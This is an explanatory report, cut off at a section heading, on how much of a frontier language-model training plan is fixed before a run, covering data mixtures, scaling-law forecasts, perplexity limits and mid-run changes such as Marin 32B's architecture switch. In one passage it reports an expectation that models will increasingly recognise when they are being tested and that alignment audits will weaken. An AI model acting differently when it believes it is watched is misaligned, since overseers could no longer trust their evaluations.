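# How much of a frontier AI training plan is fixed before the run begins

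## What does a training plan contain, and in what senses can it be fixed?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and train the model by adjusting them a little at a time, over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of specialised processors (GPUs). The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a handful of companies build them. Before one of these companies commits the processors, its staff make a training plan, which sets how large the model will be, what text it will learn from and roughly how long training will take.

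The leading companies keep most of their training plans private. The fullest public accounts come from open projects, above all Olmo, a series of models by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and is almost certainly much smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The terms used in its plan and the order of its training stages probably apply to frontier models too, but its numbers do not.

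### One model, stage by stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. Pretraining and the two short stages that follow it took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It receives a passage cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average penalty for these predictions, and the penalty is larger when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. Slightly simplified from AI Engineer's *Pretraining & midtraining*, a guide for practitioners, the formula is L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), where n is the number of scored positions. If the passage is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat"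 a probability of 0.5, the penalty there is 0.69; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of November 2026, reports a loss of about 0.76 for one of the company's recent models on the company's internal code, which works out to a perplexity of about 2.1.

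After each batch of text, a rule called the optimizer makes small changes to the model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. Each change depends on the slope of the loss at the current weights and on the last few changes. The learning rate scales the size of the changes. Larger changes can reduce the loss faster but can also overshoot, so teams commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

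The data mixture sets the share of training data that comes from each source. During the run, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that moment. The team can resume training from a checkpoint, or go back to one and train differently from there.

Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, first for about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then for 35 days on 1,024. Mid-training, on a mixture richer in code, mathematics and question answering, took about a day and a half, and a further stage of about one day trained the model to handle long documents. These late stages are short, but they can matter a great deal. In the previous generation, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), pretraining used at least 90% of the compute and mid-training 5–10%. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 scored 10.4 on a test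 of how-to procedures at the end of pretraining, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training. Mid-training therefore doubled the score with a tenth of the compute or less. This is one test on one small model, and the 1-billion-weight version's score fell from 6.4 to 6.0 during post-training. Still, a plan that settles pretraining and little else may leave much of the final model's ability undecided.

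Post-training turns the predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. The Olmo 3 team trained first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An RL environment is the setting for an attempt, such as a folder containing a faulty program, along with a tool for editing it. The grader produces the score. In this example, it is a script that runs the repaired program against a set of tests.

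AI Engineer points out that the OLMo 2, GLM-4.5 and Krea 2 teams each use "midtraining" to mean something different. Stage names alone are not very informative, so a plan also has to state what each stage starts from and what it changes.

### The elements of a plan

A plan can specify at least ten things.

| Plan element | What the plan can specify |
| --- | --- |
| Architecture | The layout of the network and its number of weights |
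| Tokenizer | The vocabulary of text pieces, for instance whether "retraining" is one token or two |
| Compute budget | The total amount of calculation, or processors multiplied by days |
| Data | The sources, their versions, the filters and the mixture |
| Schedule | How the learning rate, the mixture and the length of text samples change as training advances |
| RL tasks | The environments, the graders and the amount of practice on each |
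| Evaluations | Which tests staff run, on which checkpoints and when |
| Safeguards | Who can reach the weights, and what containment and monitoring apply during training and internal use |
| Stopping rules | When training ends, and what would make staff halt it early |
| Release criteria | What the finished model must show before outsiders get it |

The elements constrain one another. AI Engineer gives a common approximation for pretraining compute, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed. For Olmo 3's 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, this gives about 10²⁴ operations. A plan that fixed only this total would not fix the model, because the developer could still train one twice as large on half as much text.

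Open projects document the technical elements well, but the public sources for the last four rows are mostly company safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, and that they set conditions for halting development.

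### Four states of a plan element

Before a run, each element is in one of four states.

An entry in a training plan has a fixed value when the plan gives the number or the item itself. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later 7-billion-weight model, keeps most of Olmo 3's settings so that the two can be compared. One of these is the mid-training arrangement of the larger Olmo 3, two runs on 100 billion tokens each. Anyone who has such a plan can check afterwards whether the developers followed it.

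A plan can fix the rule for making a decision while the outcome depends on later events. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the company's "High" capability level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". These requirements are set before anyone knows which level a model will reach.

A declared limit rules out some outcomes and leaves the rest open. OpenAI's perplexity post proposes one for the whole industry, under which developers would commit not to exceed a certain measured level until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. The post gives no number for that level, so the proposal doesn't rule out any outcome until someone sets one.

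The remaining state is open choice, in which the plan leaves an item undecided. Much of Olmo 3's post-training was probably like this. The team ran each stage several times with different learning rates and other settings. After the 56 days, it trained Olmo 3.1 Think with more RL because longer RL improved the results. It seems unlikely that the team could have written down the final settings in advance.

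If two engineers have the same plan and the same measurements, a rule requires them to do the same thing, while a limit lets them act differently as long as neither crosses it. A sentence such as "we will stop if the risk becomes unacceptable" is closer to an open choice, though worded like a rule, if the plan does not say who measures the risk and what level counts as unacceptable. Two conscientious engineers following it could stop a month apart.

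### What "the data mixture is fixed" can mean

The data mixture shows how much hangs on the state. Suppose a developer tells a reviewer that the mixture is fixed.

If the data mix is fixed as a set of values, the plan contains percentages, and the reviewer should ask what they are percentages of. AI Engineer gives an example in which training software picks two sources equally often, document by document. Documents from the first source contain 100 tokens each and documents from the second contain 900, so the model gets 10% of its tokens from the first and 90% from the second. Calling this mix "half and half" would be accurate for documents but could mislead a reviewer about tokens. A list of sources is even less informative, because it doesn't show how much of each source the model trains on. Ettinger and colleagues separate their data pool, 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for pretraining,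 from the mix they drew from it, which has about 6 trillion tokens and deliberately over-represents some material.

It may instead mean a fixed rule. Researchers at Stanford and the Allen Institute, in *Olmix* (2026), start from the observation that developers keep adding, removing, splitting and revising datasets while they build a model, whereas most methods for choosing a mixture assume a list that never changes. Their rule keeps the existing ratios for the sources that an update leaves alone and recomputes the ratios only for those that it touches. Over five successive updates this did as well as recomputing everything, with 74% less compute, and beat training without any mixing by 11.6% on later tasks. A developer who follows this rule could end with percentages that appear nowhere in the approved plan and still have kept to it. The reviewer would have approved a whole family of mixtures.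 (The updates in *Olmix* imitate the development of a model in general, so they are not evidence that anyone swaps datasets in the middle of a frontier run.)

A declared limit could be, for example, "no more than a fifth synthetic text" or "no questions from the tests we use for evaluation". Ettinger and colleagues enforced a limit of this type for one branch of Olmo 3 by making sure its RL tasks did not overlap with the pretraining and mid-training data. The shares of the data mix can change every week within such a limit.

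If the plan leaves the data mixture open, "fixed" can only mean that staff promise to choose one before training starts, so a reviewer learns only the deadline for that choice.

One plan can contain values, rules and blanks at once. For Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, the team tested individual sources in quick experiments and then ran what it calls integration tests on candidate mixes. A plan could give the pretraining percentages as values and the mid-training testing procedure as a rule, while leaving the mid-training percentages blank. Saying only that the mixture is fixed would leave out these differences.

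### Restoring a plan and changing it

Hardware fails during runs of this length. Ettinger and colleagues include the time for all crash resumptions in their pretraining figures. When a processor fails, staff load the last checkpoint and continue, which returns the run to its plan if the checkpoint saved enough of the run's state.

The weights alone are enough to use a model. To continue training it faithfully, as AI Engineer explains, a team may also need the optimizer's memory of recent steps, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place reached in the data. If the team loses its place in the data, the model will train on some text twice or miss some, a change that nobody decided on. Even a complete checkpoint does not guarantee an identical continuation. PyTorch, a widely used training library, does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical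 results across software releases, platforms and types of processor. A reviewer who required exact repetition would therefore have to treat every restart as a breach.

So a workable definition has to be about settings. Restoring means going back to a saved state and continuing as the plan provides. Changing means continuing with at least one setting that the plan does not provide for. Developers do this during pretraining.

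Outsiders cannot always tell whether a change made during a run altered the training plan. Olmo 3's training moved from 512 GPUs to 1,024 after nine and a half days. If each update to the weights still used the same amount of text, the move only saved time. If the amount of text per update grew with the number of GPUs, the optimizer took different steps, and a plan with a fixed batch size would have changed.

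Whether something counts as a change also depends on whether and how the plan specifies that element. If the plan gives a learning rate as a value, lowering it after a sudden jump in the loss is a change. If the plan's rule is to go back one checkpoint and halve the learning rate after a jump, the same action follows the plan. If the plan doesn't cover a decision, making it during the run doesn't violate the plan, but it gives the reviewer information that was not in the plan when it was up for approval.

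### Runs and models

A training run is one continuous effort to adjust a set of weights, including any restarts. One model can come from several runs. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, the team did two mid-training runs in parallel and merged the results into a single set of weights. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 averages the weights from three final runs of 50 billion tokens each, which differed only in the order of the data.

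Conversely, one pretrained base can be used to make many models. The Olmo 3 team turned its base into a version that reasons at length before it answers and a version that replies directly, and also applied RL straight to the smaller base. At the frontier, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the company hoped to use the same base model for more RL runs. Whoever approves a pretraining run therefore does not yet know which models will come out of it, or how many.

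### Why the question came up in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a mandatory risk assessment when training of a new frontier model starts, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. An assessment at that point requires a plan that is meaningful to its reader. Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter piece *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen even the original November date.

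## How well can the result of pretraining be predicted before it starts?

A risk assessment made on the day training starts must rely on forecasts because there is no model to examine yet. Developers can forecast the final pretraining loss fairly well if they have already trained many smaller models in the same way. They are much worse at forecasting what a model with that loss will be able to do. The public evidence on both points comes mostly from runs far smaller than those of the leading companies.

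### How teams settle a recipe

A recipe is the combination of architecture, tokenizer, optimizer, data mixture and schedule that a team uses for a run. Teams settle much of it with ablations, in which they train small models that differ in a single choice and keep the best one. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, lists its own ablations in *Selected Experiment Reports*. The team compared tokenizers and chose the one from Llama 3, Meta's open model. It also found that a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token, beat an ordinary model of similar size. Several ideas made little difference. For example, reformatting Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange pages for the last stage of training gave no major improvement in any of the three tests.

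An ablation result can stop applying when other parts of the training setup change. The Marin team once compared ways of lowering the learning rate and found that a smooth decline along a cosine curve worked best. It noted that another schedule, which holds the rate steady for most of the run and drops it near the end, "isn't terrible". Marin's later Delphi models use that other schedule, with the drop over the last 20% of training. They also use a different optimizer from Marin's earlier models, so the old result may no longer apply.

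A choice that helps a model with one billion weights may hurt one with a hundred billion. To catch this, developers train the same recipe at several sizes, called a scaling ladder, and look at the trend across them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes using both ladders and ablations to make pretraining decisions for a model with a trillion weights, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. The practice therefore isn't confined to small open projects.

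A ladder can also give a team a rule for setting up larger runs. Marin's Delphi recipe turns a compute budget into a full set of model settings, so anyone who knows the recipe and the budget could work out the settings before the run. For a budget of 10²³ operations, Marin's *About Delphi* lists a model with 25 billion weights and 51 layers, trained on 628 billion tokens. The recipe also lowers the learning rate for longer runs by multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of tokens in the run and T₀ is a reference length of 2.5 billion tokens. For 628 billion tokens, this correction alone cuts the rate to about 0.19 of its reference value.

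The last check before a big run is often a complete run at an intermediate size. Marin reused the data mixture and schedule from its 8-billion-weight model for one with 32 billion weights. Marin reports that most of this transferred, but the loss became unstable after 70,000 steps, which had not happened with the smaller model.

### The scaling law and its errors

Teams use the ladder to fit a scaling law, a formula that links compute to loss. The simplest version is

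L = E + A·C^(−b)

where L is the final loss and C is the compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets how far above the floor the small runs sit, and b sets how fast extra compute closes the gap. A common version, often called the Chinchilla law, splits compute into the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D: L = E + A₁N^(−α₁) + A₂D^(−α₂). The team then has five numbers to estimate, often from a few dozen runs.

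As an invented example of extrapolation, suppose a team measures compute, C, in multiples of its largest trial run, and its fit gives E = 1.80, A = 0.60 and b = 0.15. The trial run has C = 1, so its loss is 2.40. Now suppose the true value of b is 0.13.

| Size of the planned run | Forecast loss (b = 0.15) | Actual loss (b = 0.13) | Compute actually needed to reach the forecast loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
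| 1× | 2.400 | 2.400 | 1× |
| 10× | 2.225 | 2.245 | 14× |
| 100× | 2.101 | 2.130 | about 200× |
| 1,000× | 2.013 | 2.044 | about 2,900× |

The error in the loss grows only from 0.020 to 0.031, but the error in compute is much larger. To reach the forecast loss, the team needs C^(0.15/0.13) instead of C, so at 10 times the trial run it needs 1.4 times the planned compute, and at 1,000 times it needs 2.9 times as much. This happens because the curve is so flat at large sizes that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A team that fixes its compute can therefore usually forecast the loss accurately, but a team that commits to a certain loss and forecasts the compute could run out of money.

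The example is easier than a real forecast because only b is wrong. Real teams don't know the floor either, and a lower floor with a smaller b can give almost the same curve through the small runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much this ambiguity affects forecasts. The standard procedure starts a search from many initial guesses and keeps the fit with the smallest error. On four published ladders, one of them from Llama 3, they looked for other fits that matched the small runs at least as well as the standard one. When they extended all the fits to 300 times the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder, in the compute needed for a given loss.

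That range overstates the error a team should expect, because Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for the extremes. Part of the spread also came from the standard fitting procedure, whose error was 2% to 180% above the best achievable. But better fitting doesn't remove the problem, because on synthetic data two fits within 1% of the best possible error still gave compute forecasts that differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that calculates the range of forecasts from near-best fits, so that a team can report the range and not just one curve.

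Accuracy also depends on the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) tested several formulas by fitting them to low-compute runs and predicting 112 high-compute ones. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, while the Chinchilla law's error was 3.9 times as large. That error was largest, at 3.47%, for models with a near-optimal balance of weights and tokens, which is the balance developers normally want. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found in a simulation that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when the forecast goes beyond the compute range of the runs used to fit the formula, partly because the intervals assume that the formula is right.

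### Forecasts made in advance

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report is the best-known early example of a loss forecast for a very large run. The company fitted a curve to the losses of much smaller models and extended it to GPT-4, whose final loss was close to the prediction. OpenAI published the forecast only after the run had finished, alongside the result. That makes it weak evidence, because many curves fit the small runs and it's easy to find one afterwards that also fits the large run. Publishing a forecast before the run rules this out.

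The Marin team did publish a forecast in 2026. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who works on the project, wrote in May that the team had launched a mixture-of-experts model about a month earlier and registered a forecast loss of 2.252 (Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The model has 129 billion weights, with 16 billion active for any one token, and the run used about 10²³ operations. According to the summary on Backlist, the site that carries the post, the run beat the forecast, but the summary doesn't give the margin. A final loss of 2.25 or 2.10 would have beaten the forecast, but only 2.25 would show that the team had forecast well.

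Marin has published more about Delphi, a separate test with ordinary models in which every weight is active. The team registered a forecast for the largest run, also of 10²³ operations, and the final loss came within 0.2% of it. Marin says the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself. This seems to be the ratio between the largest run and the biggest of the 81 small runs, which used 3 × 10²⁰ operations. All the small runs together therefore used more than a three-hundredth of the final run's compute, though probably still a small part of it.

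*Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for seven larger Delphi runs: three at 10²¹ operations, three at 10²² and the one at 10²³. The Delphi team's forecasts had an average error of 0.018 in the loss, while a plain Chinchilla fit to the 81 small runs had an average error of 0.149, about eight times as large. If the largest run's loss was around 2, that 0.2% error is about 0.004, well below the team's average. The forecast for that run may have been lucky, or the two figures may come from slightly different measurements.

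*Meta Models* also shows that predictions can become less accurate as they extend to larger runs. Its prediction model, which takes each run's settings as input, had an average error of 0.009, lower than the Delphi team's. The error was about 0.005 at 10²¹ operations and 0.006 at 10²², then 0.032 at 10²³. There was only one run at the largest size, so the increase could be chance. The results of the runs were also already public when the predictions were made, which makes this an easier test than Marin's.

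Both of Marin's forecasts concern runs of 10²³ operations, about a tenth of what the larger Olmo 3 model needed for pretraining. Frontier runs are presumably much larger. A frontier company can do bigger trial runs, which reduces how far it has to extrapolate, so its loss forecasts may be as good as Marin's or better. But this is a guess, because no frontier company has published a forecast before a run. A scaling law is also valid for only one recipe, so the forecast may no longer hold if a company changes the data or the architecture between its trial runs and its big run.

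A team can also forecast the result after the run has started. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* predicts the final loss on mathematics from the first part of each mid-training run, with a separate fit for each combination of compute, data mix and learning rate. Such a forecast could warn a team that a run was going off course, but it comes too late for a reviewer who has to decide before the run starts.

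### From loss to abilities

Even if a developer could forecast the loss perfectly, a reviewer would still want to know what the model will be able to do, which the loss indicates only indirectly.

The Delphi team tried to forecast scores on three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Scores are hard to extrapolate directly because a model can improve without scoring higher. For example, a small model might give the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 10% and a bigger one 24%, but both would still prefer a wrong option. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the published card for one of the smaller models, says that scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. So the team forecast the probabilities and then converted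 them to scores with a curve fitted to other developers' models.

This works for an existing test that other models have already started to pass. Nobody can fit the conversion curve for an ability that no model has yet shown. That is probably the most important gap for a reviewer worried about new dangerous abilities.

In OpenAI's post on perplexity of 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that surprising new abilities arise mainly through better prediction of text, and that later methods such as reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities the model already has. OpenAI therefore tracks one number above all, each model's loss on a fixed set of text that it never trained on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the set as a snapshot of company code. Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is the same as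 the loss. Here are OpenAI's figures, with the perplexity calculated from each.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, and the basis of the original ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
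| A model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on problems the company had posed for over a year |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

The steps are small. The geometric average of the probability given to the correct next token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and about 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

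He also worries about speed. He thinks that if AI systems become good at pretraining research, a burst of improvements like the one he saw in mathematics could come as early as 2027. He attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's losses during 2026 mainly to earlier research and investment in compute, and less to automation. But he says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

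He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the new range, and he wants people to have looked for flaws in the models' safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe) by the time anyone first uses the models. The industry-wide limits he proposes would be based on perplexity and other measurements. An advance in monitoring would let developers cross a limit, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He gives no date for a first limit, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. Hindustan Times raises the question of whether rivals, particularly Anthropic and the makers of open-weight models, would accept a shared cap.

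### How much the loss leaves out

One of the four weaknesses Pachocki lists in perplexity as a shared measure is that it doesn't change when a model reasons at length before answering, though such reasoning makes the model far more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was larger. If he's right, a reviewer who knew only the forecast loss of each new base model in those years would have expected almost no change, while the models were in fact becoming much more useful. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

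Laboratories' losses are also hard to compare because they test on different text and train on different mixtures. The loss is an average per token, so it also depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text. A passage with a total penalty of 80 has a loss of 0.8 if it is cut into 100 tokens and 1.0 if it is cut into 80, though the model predicts it equally well. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, offered a partial solution. With OpenAI's permission, his team ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so the figures are directly comparable. For other laboratories, he suggested measuring the penalty per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

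Tokenizers may even distort OpenAI's own series, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts this but grants that it's possible, and says OpenAI admits that it has little test data.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about, and that nobody knows the floor. The unknown floor makes any limit hard to interpret. With a hypothetical floor of 0.60 for OpenAI's test set, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would close 44% of the remaining gap, but with a floor of 0.30 it would close only 15%. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to correspond to large leaps in intelligence, so the same fall could produce very different gains in the two cases. Scaling-law fits might estimate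 the floor, but they are the same fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei found to be so loose.

A limit on perplexity still has an advantage over a limit on compute. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argued that much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A developer could stay within a compute limit and still train a much stronger model, while a perplexity limit would cover at least the part of the gain that comes from pretraining.

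A perplexity limit would be most useful if a reviewer could apply it to a forecast before the run. The range that Pachocki singles out, 0.68 to 0.70, is 0.02 wide, and the Delphi team's average error was 0.018. The comparison is loose because the two losses come from different text, and an error of that size on a loss near 2 would probably be smaller on one near 0.7. Still, a reviewer with a forecast of 0.70 might not know whether the model would land above or below a limit of 0.69. A developer could leave a margin, or agree to measure the loss during the run and stop at the limit.

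### Cost, duration and behaviour

Cost and duration are easier to forecast than loss once the plan fixes the model's size and the number of tokens. The 25-billion-weight Delphi run took 74,883 steps to process 628 billion tokens, about 8.4 million tokens per step. A team can estimate a run's duration by multiplying the number of steps by the time one step takes on its machines. As a rough example, Olmo 3's published figures show that its pretraining used about 40,700 GPU-days for roughly 10²⁴ operations. On the same GPUs at the same speed, a run of 10²³ operations would take a little under four days on 1,024 of them. Hardware failures and restarts add time, and a team has to guess how much. The cost is much less certain if the plan is to train until the model reaches a target loss, because any error in the scaling law becomes an error in the budget.

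Nothing comparable exists for predicting behaviour. Pachocki expects that, as the loss falls, the main current methods of auditing a model's alignment will work less well and models will more often recognise when they are being tested. That is a warning about a general trend, and it doesn't let a reviewer predict how a particular model will act. The loss also can't distinguish between models made from the same base. If OpenAI reuses the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it withheld and any later model it releases from that base will have the same pretraining loss.

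## What do developers change while pretraining is under way?

Developers change a good deal during pretraining. Published logs show teams restarting runs after hardware failures, repairing numerical problems, altering the architecture, switching the data, and lengthening or shortening the run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, the largest with 375 billion weights, from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team treats automatic restarts, which restore a run without changing it, as routine, and uses "interventions" only for deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code.

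### Hardware failures

The best figures on hardware come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions, and GPU faults alone caused 59%. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

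A few years earlier, handling such failures took much more manual work. Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs in 2021–22. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months and estimates that more than 70 others were automatic. For each manual restart, staff paused the run, tested the machines, took out the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. In all, more than 100 machines were taken out.

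Software now handles most restarts and machine replacements. In *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) describe how their group at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States requests 522 machines for a job that needs 512, keeping ten as spares. In May 2026 one of the group's jobs stopped producing output at step 37, with no error message. After half an hour, the software shut the job down, replaced one machine without confirming that it was faulty, and restarted the job. The second attempt trained normally until its allotted time ran out.

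After most of these failures, going back to the latest checkpoint is enough, but losing hardware can force a team to change a setting. Marin's 32-billion-weight model started on four groups of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Google could take back at short notice. By step 18,500 the team had only three groups. Each step had used 8,192 text samples, which doesn't divide by three, so the team cut the batch to 7,680. It returned to 8,192 at step 21,010, after moving to a reserved system. A 6% smaller batch for 2,510 steps probably did no harm, but the change would have broken a plan that fixed the batch size.

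### Loss spikes and the usual repairs

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. Most spikes last only a few steps, but some leave the loss permanently higher or keep growing until the weights are useless. Spikes often follow an unusually large gradient, the slope of the loss that the optimizer uses to change the weights. The most common protection is gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient if its size, called its norm, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, a gradient with a norm of 4 is scaled down to a norm of 1 and keeps its direction.

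The OPT-175B team planned to raise the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it steadily to 10% of its peak over 300 billion tokens. They departed from this schedule when the loss diverged, going back to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with a lower learning rate. Early in the run they also reduced the gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. They also had to judge which checkpoints to restart from, looking for ones after which the model's internal signals would shrink rather than grow.

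*COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights from the same period, had about 20 spikes. Each time, its developers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch of text that had triggered the spike.

A team can write a response like this into its plan. *OPEN-1B* (2026) trained a small model with a preset rule to skip five updates whenever the gradient norm before clipping exceeded 5. Two batches triggered the rule, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, so the software skipped ten updates in total. Anyone with the log could check that the developers followed the rule. The rule was enough for this small, stable run, but similar rules failed when the Marin team tried them on a model about 30 times larger.

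### Marin 32B: a new architecture at step 80,000

The Marin team trained the final version of its 32B model on 6.437 trillion tokens, mostly during the summer of 2025. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept the run going on most days. The team took the recipe from its own 8-billion-parameter model and used the same architecture as Llama 3. It expected to make changes during the run, but not to the architecture.

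For about 70,000 steps, training went roughly as planned, though the loss spiked more often than it had with the smaller model. It recovered quickly after each spike, so the team continued the run and added protections. The gradient norm was usually around 0.2, and higher values often came just before a spike, so at about step 56,400 the team lowered the gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2.

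The spikes continued. At about step 72,200 the team added a filter that cut back any update, meaning the change the optimizer makes to the weights, more than two standard deviations above the recent average. The team accidentally switched the filter off between roughly steps 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made things worse. It also copied a rule from the Olmo project that skips outlying updates altogether. According to Marin's retrospective, these measures softened the spikes but never removed them.

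The loss then made a jump that the team called the "Bad Spike". The jump was small in absolute terms, but the loss never settled back to its old level, according to Marin's notes from that summer. By step 80,000, spikes were getting past every filter. The team first tried two fixes that kept the architecture. In one, which it called "necromancy", it rebuilt the optimizer's memory from the last good checkpoint so that the filter would have a valid recent average to work with. This stabilized the run for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. In the other, it kept the weights but switched to a newer optimizer called Muon. The loss looked good for a while and then began to climb. The team discarded both attempts.

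The developer concluded that the problem lay in attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens matter for the next prediction. Each token produces a list of numbers called a query, and each earlier token produces another called a key. The model multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the scores into shares of attention with an exponential formula. If there are two earlier tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, they get 73% and 27% of the attention. If the queries and keys both become three times larger during training, the scores become 18 and 9, and the first token gets more than 99.9%. Small changes in the weights can then cause abrupt changes in what the model attends to.

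QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling every query and key to a standard size before the model compares them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the growth of attention scores as the main reason for using QK-Norm in Trinity Large, a 400-billion-weight model.

The Marin team continued from the step 80,000 weights instead of starting again. It added QK-Norm, kept the optimizer state and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped once, then recovered in 200 to 300 steps, which was about 6.5 billion tokens according to Marin's notes and about 10 billion according to the later retrospective. The spikes disappeared, and the team trained for another 80,000 steps.

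| Steps | What the team did | Tokens | Part of the final model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–80,000 | Trained with the Llama-style architecture | 2.679 trillion | Yes |
| From 80,000 | Tried to rescue that architecture | About 0.02 trillion | No |
| 80,000–160,000 | Trained with QK-Norm | 2.684 trillion | Yes |
| 160,000–192,000 | First cooldown | 1.074 trillion | No |
| 160,000–192,000 | Second cooldown | 1.074 trillion | Yes |

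About 42% of the final model's training tokens (2.679 of 6.437 trillion) came before the switch to an architecture with QK-Norm. If a reviewer had approved the original plan, its architecture would have been out of date for the other 58%. Nobody trained a comparison model with QK-Norm from the start, so it is unclear whether that would have produced a better or worse model.

The Marin team could have avoided the switch. Other developers had already reported that QK-Norm protects large models against spikes, and the team admits that it was too confident. But it had some evidence for its confidence, because its trial runs with 22 and 70 billion weights, one below and one above the planned size, had been smooth without QK-Norm. Spikes probably didn't appear in those runs because they were much shorter.

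### Marin 32B: the discarded cooldown

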